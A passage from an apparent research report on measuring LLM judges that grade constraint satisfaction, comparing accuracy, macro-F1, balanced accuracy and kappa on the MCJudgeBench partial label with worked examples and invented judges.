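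The unstable verdicts might be on constraints that are close to a boundary between labels. Lee and colleagues suggest that the less stable judges separate yes, partial and no poorly, so a little randomness can change the verdict. This is plausible, but they break instability down by constraint type and number of constraints, not by gold label. Partly met constraints also can't account for all the changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning changed its verdict on about 92 constraints, and only 33 are partial, so at least 59 of the changes were on constraints that humans had labelled yes or no.

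Lee and colleagues also reordered and reformatted the judge's prompt without changing its meaning. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning, this changed whether a verdict was correct in 4.7% of comparisons, and 52% of those changes turned a wrong verdict into a right one. The prompt's form therefore affected verdicts on particular constraints without making the judge consistently more or less accurate.

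### How little 33 partials can settle

Suppose a judge recognises 10 of the 33 partly met constraints. Its recall on partial is 0.30, but another set of 33 constraints of the same kind would probably give a different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions that works reasonably well on small samples, estimates the range. With p = 10/33, n = 33 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

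centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) = 0.324

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n) = 0.150

The interval runs from 0.17 to 0.47. The judge might recognise one partly met constraint in six, or nearly half of them. Invented results for the other labels show how much more the benchmark can establish about yes:

| Gold label | Recognised | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 500 of 555 | 0.90 | 0.87–0.92 |
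| No | 40 of 65 | 0.62 | 0.49–0.72 |
| Partial | 10 of 33 | 0.30 | 0.17–0.47 |
| Partial, easy split only | 2 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.12–0.77 |

The easy split has only five partials, too few to measure recall on that label. The hard and complex splits are not much better, with 12 and 16. This benchmark therefore could provide almost no support for a claim that judges handle partial satisfaction better on easy instructions than on complex ones.

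These intervals are also too narrow, because they treat every constraint as an independent case. One fault in a response can affect several constraints, as when a missing explanation led annotators to mark three constraints "no". If the 33 partials came from 11 responses with three each, and the judge's successes within a response had a correlation of 0.5, the usual correction would divide the sample size by 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 2. That would leave the equivalent of about 16 independent partials and widen the interval to 0.14–0.54. Lee and colleagues do not report how the partials are spread over the instructions, so the real correction could be smaller or larger.

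Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, avoid guessing this correlation. They randomly draw whole responses, with replacement, to form a new sample of the original size, then recalculate the difference in accuracy between two judges. They repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. Because constraints on the same response stay together in each sample, the interval reflects their correlation. The same procedure would work for F1 on partial if the individual verdicts were available.

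Comparing two judges on the same constraints is somewhat easier, since both face the same difficult cases, but 33 partials is still a small sample. For example, one judge might recognise 14 and the other 10, with eight recognised by both, six by the first alone and two by the second alone. Only these last eight, on which the judges differ, help show which judge is better. If the judges were equally good, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur 29% of the time.

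Small changes in performance on partial also have a large effect on macro-F1. If a judge gives 20 partial verdicts and 10 are correct, its F1 on partial is 2 × 10 / (33 + 20) = 0.377. If it correctly changed four wrong yes verdicts to partial, its F1 on partial would rise to 2 × 14 / (33 + 24) = 0.491. Macro-F1 would rise by about 0.04, which is the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

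Gemini leads Sonnet on accuracy by 19 constraints, with 93 errors to Sonnet's 112. Whether that lead exceeds chance depends on how many errors the two judges share. McNemar's test, the usual one for paired results like these, divides the lead by the square root of the number of constraints that exactly one judge got right. The lead is significant at the 5% level only if the judges share at least 56 errors, or 38% of the constraints that either got wrong. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* found much less overlap, 16% to 21% on average, among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Rao and Callison-Burch, however, found that judges often repeat one another's wrong verdicts. The overlap on MCJudgeBench may be high enough if most judges give partly met constraints a yes, but neither judge's first place is secure.

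The general order of the labels by performance is more credible than any single score because it recurs across judges from several developers. However, all the judges graded the same 33 partial cases, so if those cases are unrepresentative, the results would be misleading for every judge.

Small samples also make performance on in-between labels hard to measure in other evaluations. *Architecture Matters* (2026) studied question-answering systems that search poisoned collections of documents, and used an LLM judge to sort 384 responses into seven categories. The judge agreed with humans on 86.5% of them. Its F1 was 0.924 for the 210 confident, correct answers but only 0.222 for the 13 uncertain, correct ones. It labelled two of those 13 correctly, which gives a Wilson interval for recall of 0.04 to 0.42. However, not every rare category had low recall. The judge found all 16 "correct with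 detection" responses, although more than half of its verdicts with that label were wrong.

### Newer judges

No study appears to report F1 on the partial label for individual constraints using judges newer than those in MCJudgeBench. Most recent tests of judges use only two labels. *RubricEval* (2026) has 3,486 verdicts on instruction following, all met or not met. *LIFT* (2026) checked judges against 305 human labels, 227 valid and 78 invalid. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the majority of three annotators on 1,152 judgments, with no partial label. Rao and Callison-Burch tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on scales with several levels, but their main results give accuracy for each dataset as a whole.

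Huang and colleagues tested three judges with all three labels on the 3,695 human-labelled pairs in DRBench Pro. Averaged over 12 reports, macro-F1 was 0.806 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.718 for Qwen 3.8 Max and 0.630 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. They give no separate scores for the labels, but even with perfect scores on the other two, Gemini 2.5 Pro would need an average F1 on partial of at least 3 × 0.806 − 2 = 0.42. That is above the ceilings for Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.2 3B on MCJudgeBench, so low scores on partial are not inevitable. The criteria in DRBench Pro ask for specific pieces of knowledge, which may make a partial answer easier to recognise.

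*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) provides data for calculating per-label scores for three newer judges. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna each graded 137 submissions to a number theory contest. They marked the written proof as correct, partial or having major issues, and did the same for any accompanying code. Partial covers a meaningful step towards a proof, a gap that is not central, or code that verifies only part of the argument. The verdicts apply to whole proofs rather than single constraints, but the scale still has a middle label.

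The published percentages determine almost the entire confusion matrix for the written proofs. For example, the judges were stricter than the human on 57 of their 411 verdicts. Of these, 46 concerned proofs that the human considered correct, so the other 11 must be partial proofs that the judges marked as having major issues. Kappa narrows down the two remaining cells:

| Human label | Judge: correct | Judge: partial | Judge: major issues | Total |
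|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 116 | 36–46 | 0–10 | 162 |
| Partial | 23 | 56 | 11 | 90 |
| Major issues | 6 | 53 | 100 | 159 |

F1 is 0.76 for correct, 0.71 to 0.74 for major issues, and 0.46 to 0.48 for partial. Partial is again the weakest label, this time because of low precision (0.36 to 0.39). The judges correctly labelled 62% of the partial proofs, but they also gave that label to many proofs that were correct or had major issues.

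The reference labels have weaknesses. Only one person graded each part of a submission, and the graders used AI-written summaries and an AI assistant, so their labels are not wholly independent of language models. The 411 verdicts come from three judges grading the same proofs, and the pooled figures may hide differences between the judges.

The order changes for the code. Humans labelled 65 of the 120 code submissions partial, 30 as having major issues and 25 correct. The same calculation gives an F1 of 0.60 to 0.67 for partial, 0.44 to 0.53 for correct and 0.36 to 0.42 for major issues. The same three judges scored best on partial when it was the most common label, but this does not prove skill, because a judge that called every code submission partial would have scored 0.70 on that label.

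## Why accuracy and macro-F1 disagree

Accuracy and macro-F1 come from the same confusion matrix but weight the labels differently. The weights in accuracy become visible when the correct verdicts are grouped by gold label:

accuracy = sum over labels of (correct verdicts for the label / all constraints)

= sum over labels of (gold total / all constraints) × (correct verdicts / gold total)

= sum over labels of prevalence × recall

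So accuracy is an average of the recalls, in which each label's weight is its share of the constraints. With the 555 yes, 65 no and 33 partial labels in MCJudgeBench:

accuracy = 0.85 × recall on yes + 0.10 × recall on no + 0.05 × recall on partial

If a judge went from recognising none of the partly met constraints to recognising all of them, its accuracy would rise by only 0.05. Recognising 33 more of the fully met constraints, or 6% of them, would raise accuracy by the same amount. One percentage point of recall on "yes" therefore raises accuracy as much as about 17 points of recall on "partial".

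Macro-F1 weights each of the three labels equally, regardless of how common it is. It also includes precision, so a false partial verdict lowers the F1 score for both partial and the correct label.

### Three invented judges

Three hypothetical judges, graded on the MCJudgeBench counts, show the effect of these weights. The always-yes judge marks every constraint "yes". The partial-as-yes judge is perfect except that it marks every partly met constraint "yes". The half-recall judge recognises half of the partly met constraints and marks the other half "yes", but it also marks 5% of the fully met constraints "partial". Its counts are averages, so they include fractions.

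| Judge | Correct of 653 | Accuracy | F1 yes | F1 no | F1 partial | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-yes | 555 | 0.850 | 0.919 | 0 | 0 | 0.306 |
| Partial-as-yes | 620 | 0.949 | 0.971 | 1 | 0 | 0.657 |
| Half-recall | 608.75 | 0.932 | 0.960 | 1 | 0.427 | 0.796 |

The always-yes judge is more accurate than eight of the 11 runs that Lee and colleagues measured, including both runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its macro-F1 is far below that of every measured run, the lowest of which was 0.441.

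The partial-as-yes judge would score higher than every measured run on both accuracy and macro-F1, yet it never detects partial satisfaction. A high macro-F1 therefore doesn't show that a judge can detect it, because very high F1 scores on the other two labels can make up for a zero on this one.

The half-recall judge recognises 16.5 partly met constraints that the partial-as-yes judge misses, and gets 27.75 fully met ones wrong in exchange:

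precision on partial = 16.5 / (16.5 + 27.75) = 0.373

F1 on partial = 2 × 16.5 / (33 + 44.25) = 0.427

Its accuracy is 0.017 lower and its macro-F1 is 0.139 higher. A similar trade-off may explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning had a higher macro-F1 than Gemini 3.1 Pro despite making 19 more errors. Part of the difference could also come from the "no" label, which has the same weight. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap between the two scores mainly to uneven performance across labels. They defend macro-F1 by arguing that the rarer labels are often more informative about a judge's reliability.

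However, a judge can raise its macro-F1 by detecting some partial cases even if most of its partial verdicts are wrong. Suppose the half-recall judge marked 160 of the fully met constraints as partial, rather than about 28. More than 90% of its partial verdicts would be wrong and its accuracy would fall to 0.73, but its macro-F1 would still be slightly above that of the partial-as-yes judge.

### Missed partials and false partials

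An F1 of about 0.43 on partial can come from opposite faults. Two more invented judges reach exactly 0.429, and neither makes any mistake apart from those listed:

| Partials recognised | Fully met constraints marked partial | Precision | Recall | F1 partial | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 33 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.429 | 0.963 |
| 33 of 33 | 88 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.429 | 0.865 |

The judge that recognises nine of the 33 partial cases should use the partial label more often, and the judge that recognises all 33 should use it less often. A developer who had only the F1 score could easily make the wrong change.

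Most judges on MCJudgeBench miss partially met constraints by labeling them "yes", but they could also be producing many false partials. A judge that marked 5% of the fully met constraints "partial" would add 28 false partials, almost as many as there are real ones. Multiplying each row of the published confusion matrices by its gold total would give the actual number of false partials.

### The same judge on a different mix

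F1 on partial also changes when the judge does not. Recall is calculated within one gold label, so it stays the same if partly met constraints become more common. Precision does not, because the false partials come from the other labels. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, give the formula for any prevalence p:

precision = recall × p / (recall × p + false rate × (1 − p))

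Among constraints whose gold label is not partial, the false rate is the share that the judge marks partial. For the half-recall judge, it is 27.75 / 620, or 4.5%. The table below varies the mix of gold labels while holding that judge's error rates for each label fixed. The two invented mixes keep MCJudgeBench's ratio of yes to no labels.

| Constraints graded | Share partial | Precision on partial | F1 partial | Accuracy |
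|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented mix | 1% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| MCJudgeBench, hard split | 3.6% | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| MCJudgeBench, all | 5.1% | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| MCJudgeBench, complex split | 8.6% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Invented mix | 25% | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

This judge recognises exactly half of the partial cases in both splits, though someone comparing the splits might conclude that it detects them better in complex instructions than in hard ones. Its accuracy is lower on complex instructions because partial, the label it judges worst, makes up a larger share of the cases there.

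The class mix can also change which of two judges has the higher F1, as Brabec and colleagues show for pairs of classifiers. The judge that recognises nine of 33 partials and never labels anything else partial has an F1 of 0.43 in every mix, because its precision is always 1. The half-recall judge's F1 varies with the mix, and is lower than 0.43 on the hard split but higher on the complex split. Brabec and colleagues warn that researchers could exploit this by choosing the prevalence at which their own classifier scores best, and recommend plotting F1 against prevalence.

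The newer judges that Sorani and colleagues tested on number theory proofs had an F1 of 0.46 to 0.48 on partial, but 22% of the proofs had that label. With the same error rates and only 5% partials, their F1 would fall to about 0.17 or 0.18, because they gave the label to more than a quarter of the proofs that were not partial. The comparison with MCJudgeBench is only hypothetical, since grading a proof is a different task, but we clearly cannot conclude from the published F1 scores that the newer judges are better. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, likens comparing F1 across datasets with different label shares to comparing accuracy with balanced accuracy.

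Brabec and colleagues advise against resampling the test set to match the label mix expected in use, because resampling can add large errors. They recommend measuring recall and the false-positive rate as precisely as possible, then putting the expected prevalence into the formula for precision. They also prove that the resulting uncertainty in precision is no larger than the greater of the two relative errors. With only 33 partials in the test set, the half-recall judge's recall of 0.50 has a usual 95% margin of about 0.17, or 34% in relative terms. Its false-positive rate of 4.5% has a margin of about 1.6 points, or 36%. At some prevalences, the range of plausible precisions could therefore be almost 0.36 wide, even after the formula adjusts for the label mix.

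### The case against macro-F1

Macro-F1 gives every label the same weight, a choice researchers rarely justify. Opitz examined 42 papers describing classification contests at SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, and found that macro-F1 was the most common measure. Only 10.9% of the papers gave a sensible argument for the measure they used, while 73.8% gave none or a stock phrase such as "as is standard". Fewer than a quarter included a formula.

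Label imbalance, a frequent justification for macro-F1, explains why accuracy depends mostly on the yes label, but not why yes, partial and no should count equally. Lee and colleagues also cite imbalance when they introduce macro-F1. Their later argument, that the rare labels are more informative, is a better reason to give those labels extra weight, but it still does not justify a weight of one third for each label.

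Opitz also disputes that macro-F1 treats labels equally. A change in the prevalence of one label alters the precision, and so the F1, of the others. He proposes a stricter test, which requires the score to stay the same when the number of constraints with a given gold label changes but the judge's error rates do not. Macro-F1, accuracy and kappa all fail this test.

Two different formulas are called macro-F1, but this is a smaller problem here. Using the one that Opitz and Burst recommend against would change the scores of the three invented judges by no more than 0.003. The ambiguity has caused trouble elsewhere, though. Opitz cites a SemEval team that trained and validated its system without knowing that the organisers used the other formula.

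A more serious objection concerns the size of the errors. Yes, partial and no form an order, and marking a violated constraint yes is arguably worse than marking a partly met one yes. Accuracy counts these errors equally. Macro-F1 can reverse them. Imagine a no-as-yes judge that is perfect except that it marks 33 of the 65 violated constraints yes. It makes as many errors as the partial-as-yes judge, and all of them are two steps wide instead of one. Both have an accuracy of 0.949:

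| Judge | F1 yes | F1 no | F1 partial | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-as-yes | 0.971 | 1 | 0 | 0.657 |
| No-as-yes | 0.971 | 0.660 | 1 | 0.877 |

The judge that passes 33 outright violations has a much higher macro-F1 than the judge that misses 33 partials. This is only because there are fewer partials than violations, so 33 errors affect every partial case but only half of the violations.

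### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy, which Opitz calls macro recall, is the unweighted average of the three labels' recalls. It weights each recall by one third instead of the 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 used in accuracy, so it equals the accuracy the judge would have if all three labels were equally common. It passes Opitz's test because recall does not depend on prevalence.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that it is the best measure for choosing an LLM judge. Their argument starts from what evaluators use judges for, which is often to compare how frequently two models do something. If the true frequencies differ by some amount, the judge will on average measure this difference:

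measured difference = (recall − false rate) × true difference

Suppose one model partly meets 10 percentage points more constraints than another, and the remaining constraints have the same ratio of yes to no for both models. The half-recall judge would measure a difference of about 4.6 points, because its recall minus its false-positive rate is 0.500 − 0.045 = 0.455. The partial-as-yes judge would measure no difference in partials. With two labels, recall minus false-positive rate is a rescaling of balanced accuracy, so the judge with the higher balanced accuracy preserves more of the true difference.

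Collot and colleagues tested the argument in 100,000 simulated comparisons, each with three judges and five models. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the one that ranked the models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1 and 67.5% for accuracy. The simulation had only two labels, and it drew each judge's recall and false rate at random between 0 and 1, so many judges were little better than guessing, or worse. Balanced accuracy's advantage over macro-F1 could be different for the much better judges that people would consider using.

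In one real case from Collot and colleagues, two judges graded 1,000 responses, of which 83 violated a policy. One judge found 63 of the violations and raised 133 false alarms, while the other found 47 and raised 69. The first has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75), and the second has the higher accuracy and macro-F1. Collot and colleagues call the first judge the right choice. It finds 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, which may be worthwhile for comparing models but not if someone has to investigate every alarm.

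On the invented judges, balanced accuracy leads to the same ranking as macro-F1. The table also includes plain and weighted kappa, which come next.

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy | Kappa | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-yes | 0.850 | 0.306 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial-as-yes | 0.949 | 0.657 | 0.667 | 0.775 | 0.873 |
| Half-recall | 0.932 | 0.796 | 0.817 | 0.757 | 0.848 |
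| No-as-yes | 0.949 | 0.877 | 0.831 | 0.778 | 0.718 |

Ferrer shows that balanced accuracy also weights errors implicitly, in inverse proportion to how common each error's gold label is. On MCJudgeBench, an error on a partially met constraint therefore counts 17 times as much as an error on a fully met one, and twice as much as an error on a violated one. The second ratio is hard to justify because it treats overlooking a partial failure as worse than overlooking a complete one. The weights also change with the test set. An error on a partially met constraint counts 24 times as much as an error on a fully met one on the hard split, and nine times as much on the complex split.

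It also penalizes false partials even less than macro-F1 does. The half-recall judge could mark half of the fully met constraints, about 277, as partial and still match the partial-as-yes judge on this metric. The half-recall judge's accuracy would then be 0.55.

Giving rare labels more weight also magnifies the effect of errors in the gold labels, as Collot and colleagues acknowledge. Each of the 33 partial labels accounts for 0.01 of balanced accuracy. If annotators mislabelled three of them, a judge's score could be off by 0.03. The MCJudgeBench agreement check was too small to rule this out.

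Averaging across labels can also hide a weak one. Opitz reanalysed a SemEval contest on classifying tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Two systems tied for the highest balanced accuracy, 68.1%, but one had recalls ranging from 51.4% to 87.8%. Another system, with a balanced accuracy of 66.9%, had recalls between 64.0% and 69.8% and the highest accuracy of the top eight. Opitz suggests the geometric mean of the recalls for people who need good performance on every label. The partial-as-yes judge would score zero on this measure, because a recall of zero on any label makes the geometric mean zero. The half-recall judge would score 0.78.

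The score for a single label can also hide weak performance on part of that label. Bellinger, Corizzo and Japkowicz (2023), in *Performance Estimation bias in Class Imbalance with Minority Subconcepts*, built 16 datasets whose rare class contained several subgroups of different sizes. Across the datasets, overall balanced accuracy correlated at 0.97 with performance on the largest subgroup but only 0.56 with performance on the smallest. The partial label probably has subgroups too, such as missing details, incomplete lists and lapses of tone. If most partials are missing details, a judge that notices those but never a lapse of tone could still have respectable recall on partial. MCJudgeBench has only about four partials for each of its eight constraint types, too few to check whether this happens.

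Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, object to single scores for a related reason. They made small edits to scientific claims and measured two rates: how often a judge kept its verdict when the correct verdict stayed the same, and how often it changed its verdict when the correct one changed. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so it still averages 50%. With the first rate matched at about 94.5%, the seven judges averaged only 31.9% on the second. A similar test for partial satisfaction would delete one required detail from a response that fully meets a constraint and check whether the verdict changes from yes to partial. The result would not depend on how rare partial cases are in the test set.

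### Weighted kappa

Of the measures in the table, only weighted kappa takes account of how far apart two labels are. In its linear version, confusing yes with partial or partial with no counts as one step, and confusing yes with no counts as two:

weighted kappa = 1 − average distance / average distance expected by chance

The partial-as-yes judge is off by one step on 33 of the 653 constraints, so its average distance is 33 / 653 = 0.051. A judge that assigned the same verdicts to constraints at random would average 0.399. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.051 / 0.399 = 0.873. The no-as-yes judge scores 0.718, so weighted kappa sensibly ranks it below the partial-as-yes judge.

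But this makes weighted kappa a poor way to detect missed partial satisfaction. It counts marking a partial as yes as a small error, so a judge that never recognises partial satisfaction can score 0.873, higher than the half-recall judge's 0.848. Both kinds of kappa rank these two judges in the same order as accuracy does. Linear weights also penalise a partial marked yes and a yes marked partial equally, so they do not distinguish over-crediting from under-crediting.

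Researchers disagree about whether to use kappa to evaluate judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, made it their main measure for 21 judges because raw agreement includes agreement by chance. The always-yes judge supports their argument, since it has an accuracy of 0.850 but a kappa of 0. Collot and colleagues reply that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true label is known, and that kappa can fall towards zero when one label is rare.

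Norman and colleagues report that kappa was on average 38.6 points lower than raw agreement on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between two responses. The size of this correction is misleading in one respect. Balanced labels lower chance agreement, but Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to balanced labels raising it. With three equally common labels, Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of about 0.77, not the 0.51 they found. Much of that difference probably arises because they left human ties out of the raw agreement.

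### When accuracy is the right measure

Accuracy is the right measure when every wrong verdict is equally bad and the test set has the same mix of labels as the constraints the judge will grade in use. Suppose a person checks every verdict and spends a minute correcting each wrong one. On 653 constraints like those in MCJudgeBench, the partial-as-yes judge would need 33 minutes of corrections and the half-recall judge about 44. Someone choosing by macro-F1 or balanced accuracy would pick the half-recall judge, which takes longer to correct.

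There is also a theoretical argument for accuracy. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) tests whether a measure ranks classifiers by their usefulness for at least some fixed set of gains and losses. Accuracy passes, but balanced accuracy fails because the losses it implies change with the label frequencies, as Ferrer showed.

However, the two conditions are demanding. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) argues that accuracy is meaningful only when all errors are equally serious, prevalence is stable and the people affected agree on the trade-offs, and says this is rare in practice. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) also notes that accuracy implicitly assumes the mix of classes will be the same in use as in the test.

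MCJudgeBench is unlikely to meet either condition for most users. A small model wrote all of its responses, and a stronger model would probably leave fewer constraints unmet. Most users also probably consider some errors worse than others. Ferrer divides a judge's total cost by that of the best judge that ignores its input, and recommends discarding any judge whose result exceeds 1. If all errors have equal costs, the best such judge is the always-yes judge, with 98 errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning made 112, a ratio of 1.14, so a user who considered all errors equal should save the money and mark everything yes, which few people would accept.

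Ferrer's alternative is to state the costs openly. The expected cost of a judge is the sum, over every kind of error, of its price times its frequency. Both the price and the prevalence can be set to fit the intended use. For the partial-as-yes and half-recall judges, only two prices matter:

cost of partial-as-yes = 33 × price of a missed partial

cost of half-recall = 16.5 × price of a missed partial + 27.75 × price of a false partial

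The half-recall judge is better if missing a case of partial satisfaction is at least 1.7 times as bad as giving a false partial verdict. Someone screening medical instructions for omitted warnings would probably weigh misses that heavily, but someone who sends every partial verdict to a busy expert might not. Both can choose a judge without deciding whether partial satisfaction should count for a third of the total score.

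The share of partials can change which judge is more accurate, even when all errors count equally. When partials make up more than 8.2% of cases, the half-recall judge makes fewer errors than the partial-as-yes judge. The complex split has 8.6% partials, so the half-recall judge would average 15.1 errors there and the partial-as-yes judge 16. On that split, the judge that detects partial satisfaction also has the higher accuracy.

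## Why partial is often read as yes

When a constraint's gold label in MCJudgeBench was "partial", most judges answered "yes" more often than "partial". Lee and colleagues call this a tendency to over-credit, or to give a more favourable verdict than the gold label. The finding compares only the "yes" and "partial" counts, so "yes" need not be the verdict on most of these constraints. For example, a judge that marked 13 of the 33 "yes", 10 "partial" and 10 "no" would fit it. These constraints are also only 5% of the total, and a judge can be generous on them while being harsh on the rest.

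### Generous on partials, harsh overall

GPT-5.2 without reasoning judged 506 of the 653 constraints correctly and 147 incorrectly. Humans labelled only 98 constraints no or partial, so at least 49 of the errors (147 − 98) were on constraints they labelled yes. In each of these cases GPT-5.2 gave too little credit, because yes is the most favourable verdict.

GPT-5.2's three F1 scores add up to 3 × 0.592 = 1.776, which is possible only if it correctly labelled at least 23 of the 98 constraints that were not fully met. At most 75 of its 147 errors were therefore on those constraints, so at least 72, rather than 49, were on fully met ones.

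Suppose GPT-5.2 also marked 20 of the 33 partials yes. It would have over-credited 61% of the partly met constraints and under-credited only 13% of the fully met ones, but it would have made more than three times as many mistakes on the fully met ones. A developer whose model it graded would probably call it harsh, even though it would look lenient to someone who read only the partial row.

The same subtraction shows that Llama 3.2 3B marked down at least 52 fully met constraints and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning at least 14. Eight of the 11 runs made more than 98 errors, so all eight marked down some fully met constraints. An explanation of why judges read partial as yes will therefore fit most of these runs badly if it assumes that judges are lenient everywhere.

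### Four explanations and what they predict

There are at least four plausible reasons for the pattern, and they can operate together:

| Explanation | Where missed partials go | Fully met constraints marked down | What should change the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates: the judge expects most constraints to be met | Mostly yes | Very few | The mix of labels the judge expects |
| General leniency: the judge prefers to accept | Yes | Very few | Little, apart from changing the judge |
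| Narrow definition: the prompt discourages partial | Yes or no | Some, where the judge has doubts | The wording of the definition |
| Incomplete checking: the judge finds one required element and stops | Yes | None | Which element is missing, and where |

On MCJudgeBench, only the narrow definition predicts errors in both directions. Base rates predict errors towards whichever label is common, which is yes on this benchmark but may differ on others.

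### Base rates

MCJudgeBench has 555 fully met constraints and 33 partly met ones, or about 17 to 1. A judge that wants to be right as often as possible should pick the label that is most probable after it has read the response. By Bayes' rule:

odds of partial against yes = (probability of the evidence if partial / probability of the evidence if yes) × (33 / 555)

Partial is a better choice than yes only when the evidence is more than 16.8 times as likely in a partly met constraint as in a fully met one, because 555 constraints are labelled yes and only 33 partial (555 / 33 = 16.8). If the judge notices a kind of vague sentence that is ten times as common in partly met constraints, the odds of partial against yes are 10 / 16.8 = 0.6, or a 37% probability of partial and 63% of yes. Yes is then the sensible verdict, even though the sentence is clear evidence for partial. Choosing partial over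 no requires evidence of only about 2 to 1, since 65 constraints are labelled no.

A simple model shows how many partials such a judge would miss. Let the judge form an impression of how incomplete the response is, and let these impressions follow two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for fully met constraints and on 2 for partly met ones. A cutoff halfway between them, at 1, gets 84% of each group right. The cutoff that maximises accuracy is higher:

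cutoff = 1 + ln(16.8) / 2 = 2.41

| Cutoff | Partials recognised | Partials marked yes | Fully met marked partial | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway, 1.00 | 28 of 33 | 5 | 88 of 555 | 93 |
| Most accurate, 2.41 | 11 of 33 | 22 | 4 of 555 | 26 |

The more accurate judge labels partially satisfied cases "yes" twice as often as "partial". It has the same impressions as the judge with the halfway cutoff, so the pattern Lee and colleagues found would not by itself prove that judges fail to detect partial satisfaction.

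Some evidence suggests that judges do well on partial when it is common. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) compared an LLM judge with a human on 521 fields of bibliographic records, of which the human labelled 312 partial. The judge found 252 of these (81%), and 95% of its partial verdicts were right, for an F1 of 0.87. That is far above the ceiling of 0.51 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on MCJudgeBench. When the judge missed a partial field, it was usually too strict. But a string comparison had already settled the fields that matched exactly, so the judge had few chances to be too generous. The judge and the human also followed the same two-question procedure, which may have helped as much as the high share of partial labels.

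This explanation is weakened by the fact that the judges on MCJudgeBench were not told how common each label was. The prompt contains no examples, and each call covers one response with fewer than five constraints on average, so any expectation that most constraints are met must come from the judge's training. That is possible, but most of the judges did not act as if they were maximising accuracy, since eight runs were less accurate than a judge that always answers yes. The explanation fits best for the three runs with accuracy above 0.850, two of which, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without reasoning and Qwen3.5-4B, also had low macro-F1 scores.

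### General leniency

The best-known evidence for leniency comes from *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback (the true-positive rate) but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback (the true-negative rate).

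Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so these judges still looked accurate. A judge that correctly classified exactly 96% of the valid feedback and 25% of the invalid feedback would be right on 0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25 = 91% of the items, compared with 92.5% for a judge that accepted everything.

Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the highest share of any judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share. In the normal model used above, valid and invalid feedback are about 1.1 standard deviations apart for Gemini, and also for a judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback. Gemini therefore seems to have been about as good as the others at telling the two apart, but to have used a stricter cutoff for accepting feedback. If so, much of the judges' apparent failure to detect errors comes from where the cutoff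 is set, which a developer could change.

These results don't separate leniency from base rates. With 12 valid items for every invalid one, a judge that maximised accuracy would also accept most of the invalid feedback. A better test needs a balanced mix of labels, like the one in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026). Zhu assembled 210 short answers to science questions from prepared sentences, so the correct verdict on each element of a ten-item checklist was known in advance. About 55% of the elements were present. Zhu usually replaced an absent element with a sentence that made a different claim about the same sub-topic.

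Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly accepted 10.4% of the absent elements and wrongly rejected only 0.1% of the present ones. Neither rare labels nor annotator mistakes can account for this. But five of the 130 checklist lines produced 25 of the 85 errors. A general bias toward accepting would probably spread the errors more widely, so the wording of particular lines must matter too. Without reasoning, the same model also under-credited at least 18 fully met constraints on MCJudgeBench.

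Other judges are stricter than people. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, an LLM judge rejected 15% of the answers that humans considered correct and accepted only 3% of those they considered incorrect. It tended to reject accurate but underspecified answers, which resemble answers that partly meet a constraint. Since 72% of the answers were correct, base rates should also have pushed the judge toward accepting answers.

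*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to check whether sources supported the claims in AI-generated search answers. Of the 102 claims one annotator labelled, GPT-5.2 flagged 12 that the annotator accepted. The paper attributes this to the prompt's criterion against overstated claims, which GPT-5.2 applied to borderline cases. Together with the MCJudgeBench count, this suggests that GPT-5.2 is a fairly strict judge, though the prompts for both tasks called for strictness.

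### An early sign of the skew

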